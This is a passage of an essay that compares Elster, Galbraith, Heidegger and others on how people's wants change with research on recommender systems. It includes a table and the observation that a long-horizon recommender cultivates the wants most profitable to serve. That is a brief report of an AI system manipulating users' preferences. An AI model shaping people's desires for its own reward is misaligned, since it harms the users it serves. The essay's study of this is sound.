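The philosopher Jon Elster looked at the same problem from the perspective of the person whose preferences change. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), he discusses the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference. People come to want what is available to them without choosing to, and this reduces the discomfort of wanting what they can't have.

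He distinguishes it from learning by asking what happens when the original options return. Suppose a streaming service loses its jazz catalogue, and a jazz fan gradually comes to prefer the pop music that remains. If she goes back to jazz as soon as the service restores it, her preference for pop had adapted to what was available. If she has tried both and still prefers pop, she has probably learned something about her tastes. Few of the studies of real users restore the original options, though this would be simple to add to an experiment that already controls which options users see.

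Elster also warned against assuming that whoever benefits from a change in preferences caused it, a mistake that is common in discussions of algorithms. Rulers benefit when oppressed people resign themselves to their situation, but people may adapt for reasons of their own, and rulers may be unable to produce such a change on purpose. The commenter reallyeli later made a similar point against Russell with the by-product explanation.

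### Which of them comes closest

Each of these writers anticipated a different part of the technical work:

| Writer | What changes people's wants | Who gains | Nearest technical counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heidegger | The press gives opinion a set form, by a process he doesn't explain | Nobody in particular | Replacement of users in the simulated news site |
| Anders | Repeated consumption of mass-produced programmes | Producers | Interests that grow with exposure |
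| Galbraith | Advertising, and the example of neighbours | Firms that need reliable demand | Recommenders rewarded for later clicks |
| Marcuse | Pressure from dominant social interests | Those interests | Standards of judgement that the system can influence |
| Elster | The person's own adjustment to what is available | Possibly others, but by accident | Change as a by-product |

Galbraith comes closest to the models of incentives. He says who gains, how they gain, and why some firms should try harder than others to manage demand. His claim would be false if, for instance, companies with long development times made no more effort to do this than companies with short ones. Vance Packard's bestseller *The Hidden Persuaders* (1957) had already made the psychology of advertising notorious, but Galbraith added an economic reason for large firms to depend on it.

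Heidegger's account lacked a learning system. Galbraith's firms employ people who knowingly set out to sell things, whereas Heidegger thought that nobody was in charge but described no process that could take a planner's place. In the experiments by Krueger and colleagues, repeatedly copying the most successful learners is such a process.

Elster is the better guide to the user's psychology. The simulated users in Carroll and colleagues' work adopt convenient tastes, which is very close to what Elster calls adaptive preferences, although Elster's fox doesn't choose to change his mind. The long-horizon recommender cultivates the wants that are most profitable to serve, as Galbraith expected large companies to do. The simulation in effect combines these two ideas, and its result doesn't depend on any of Heidegger's.
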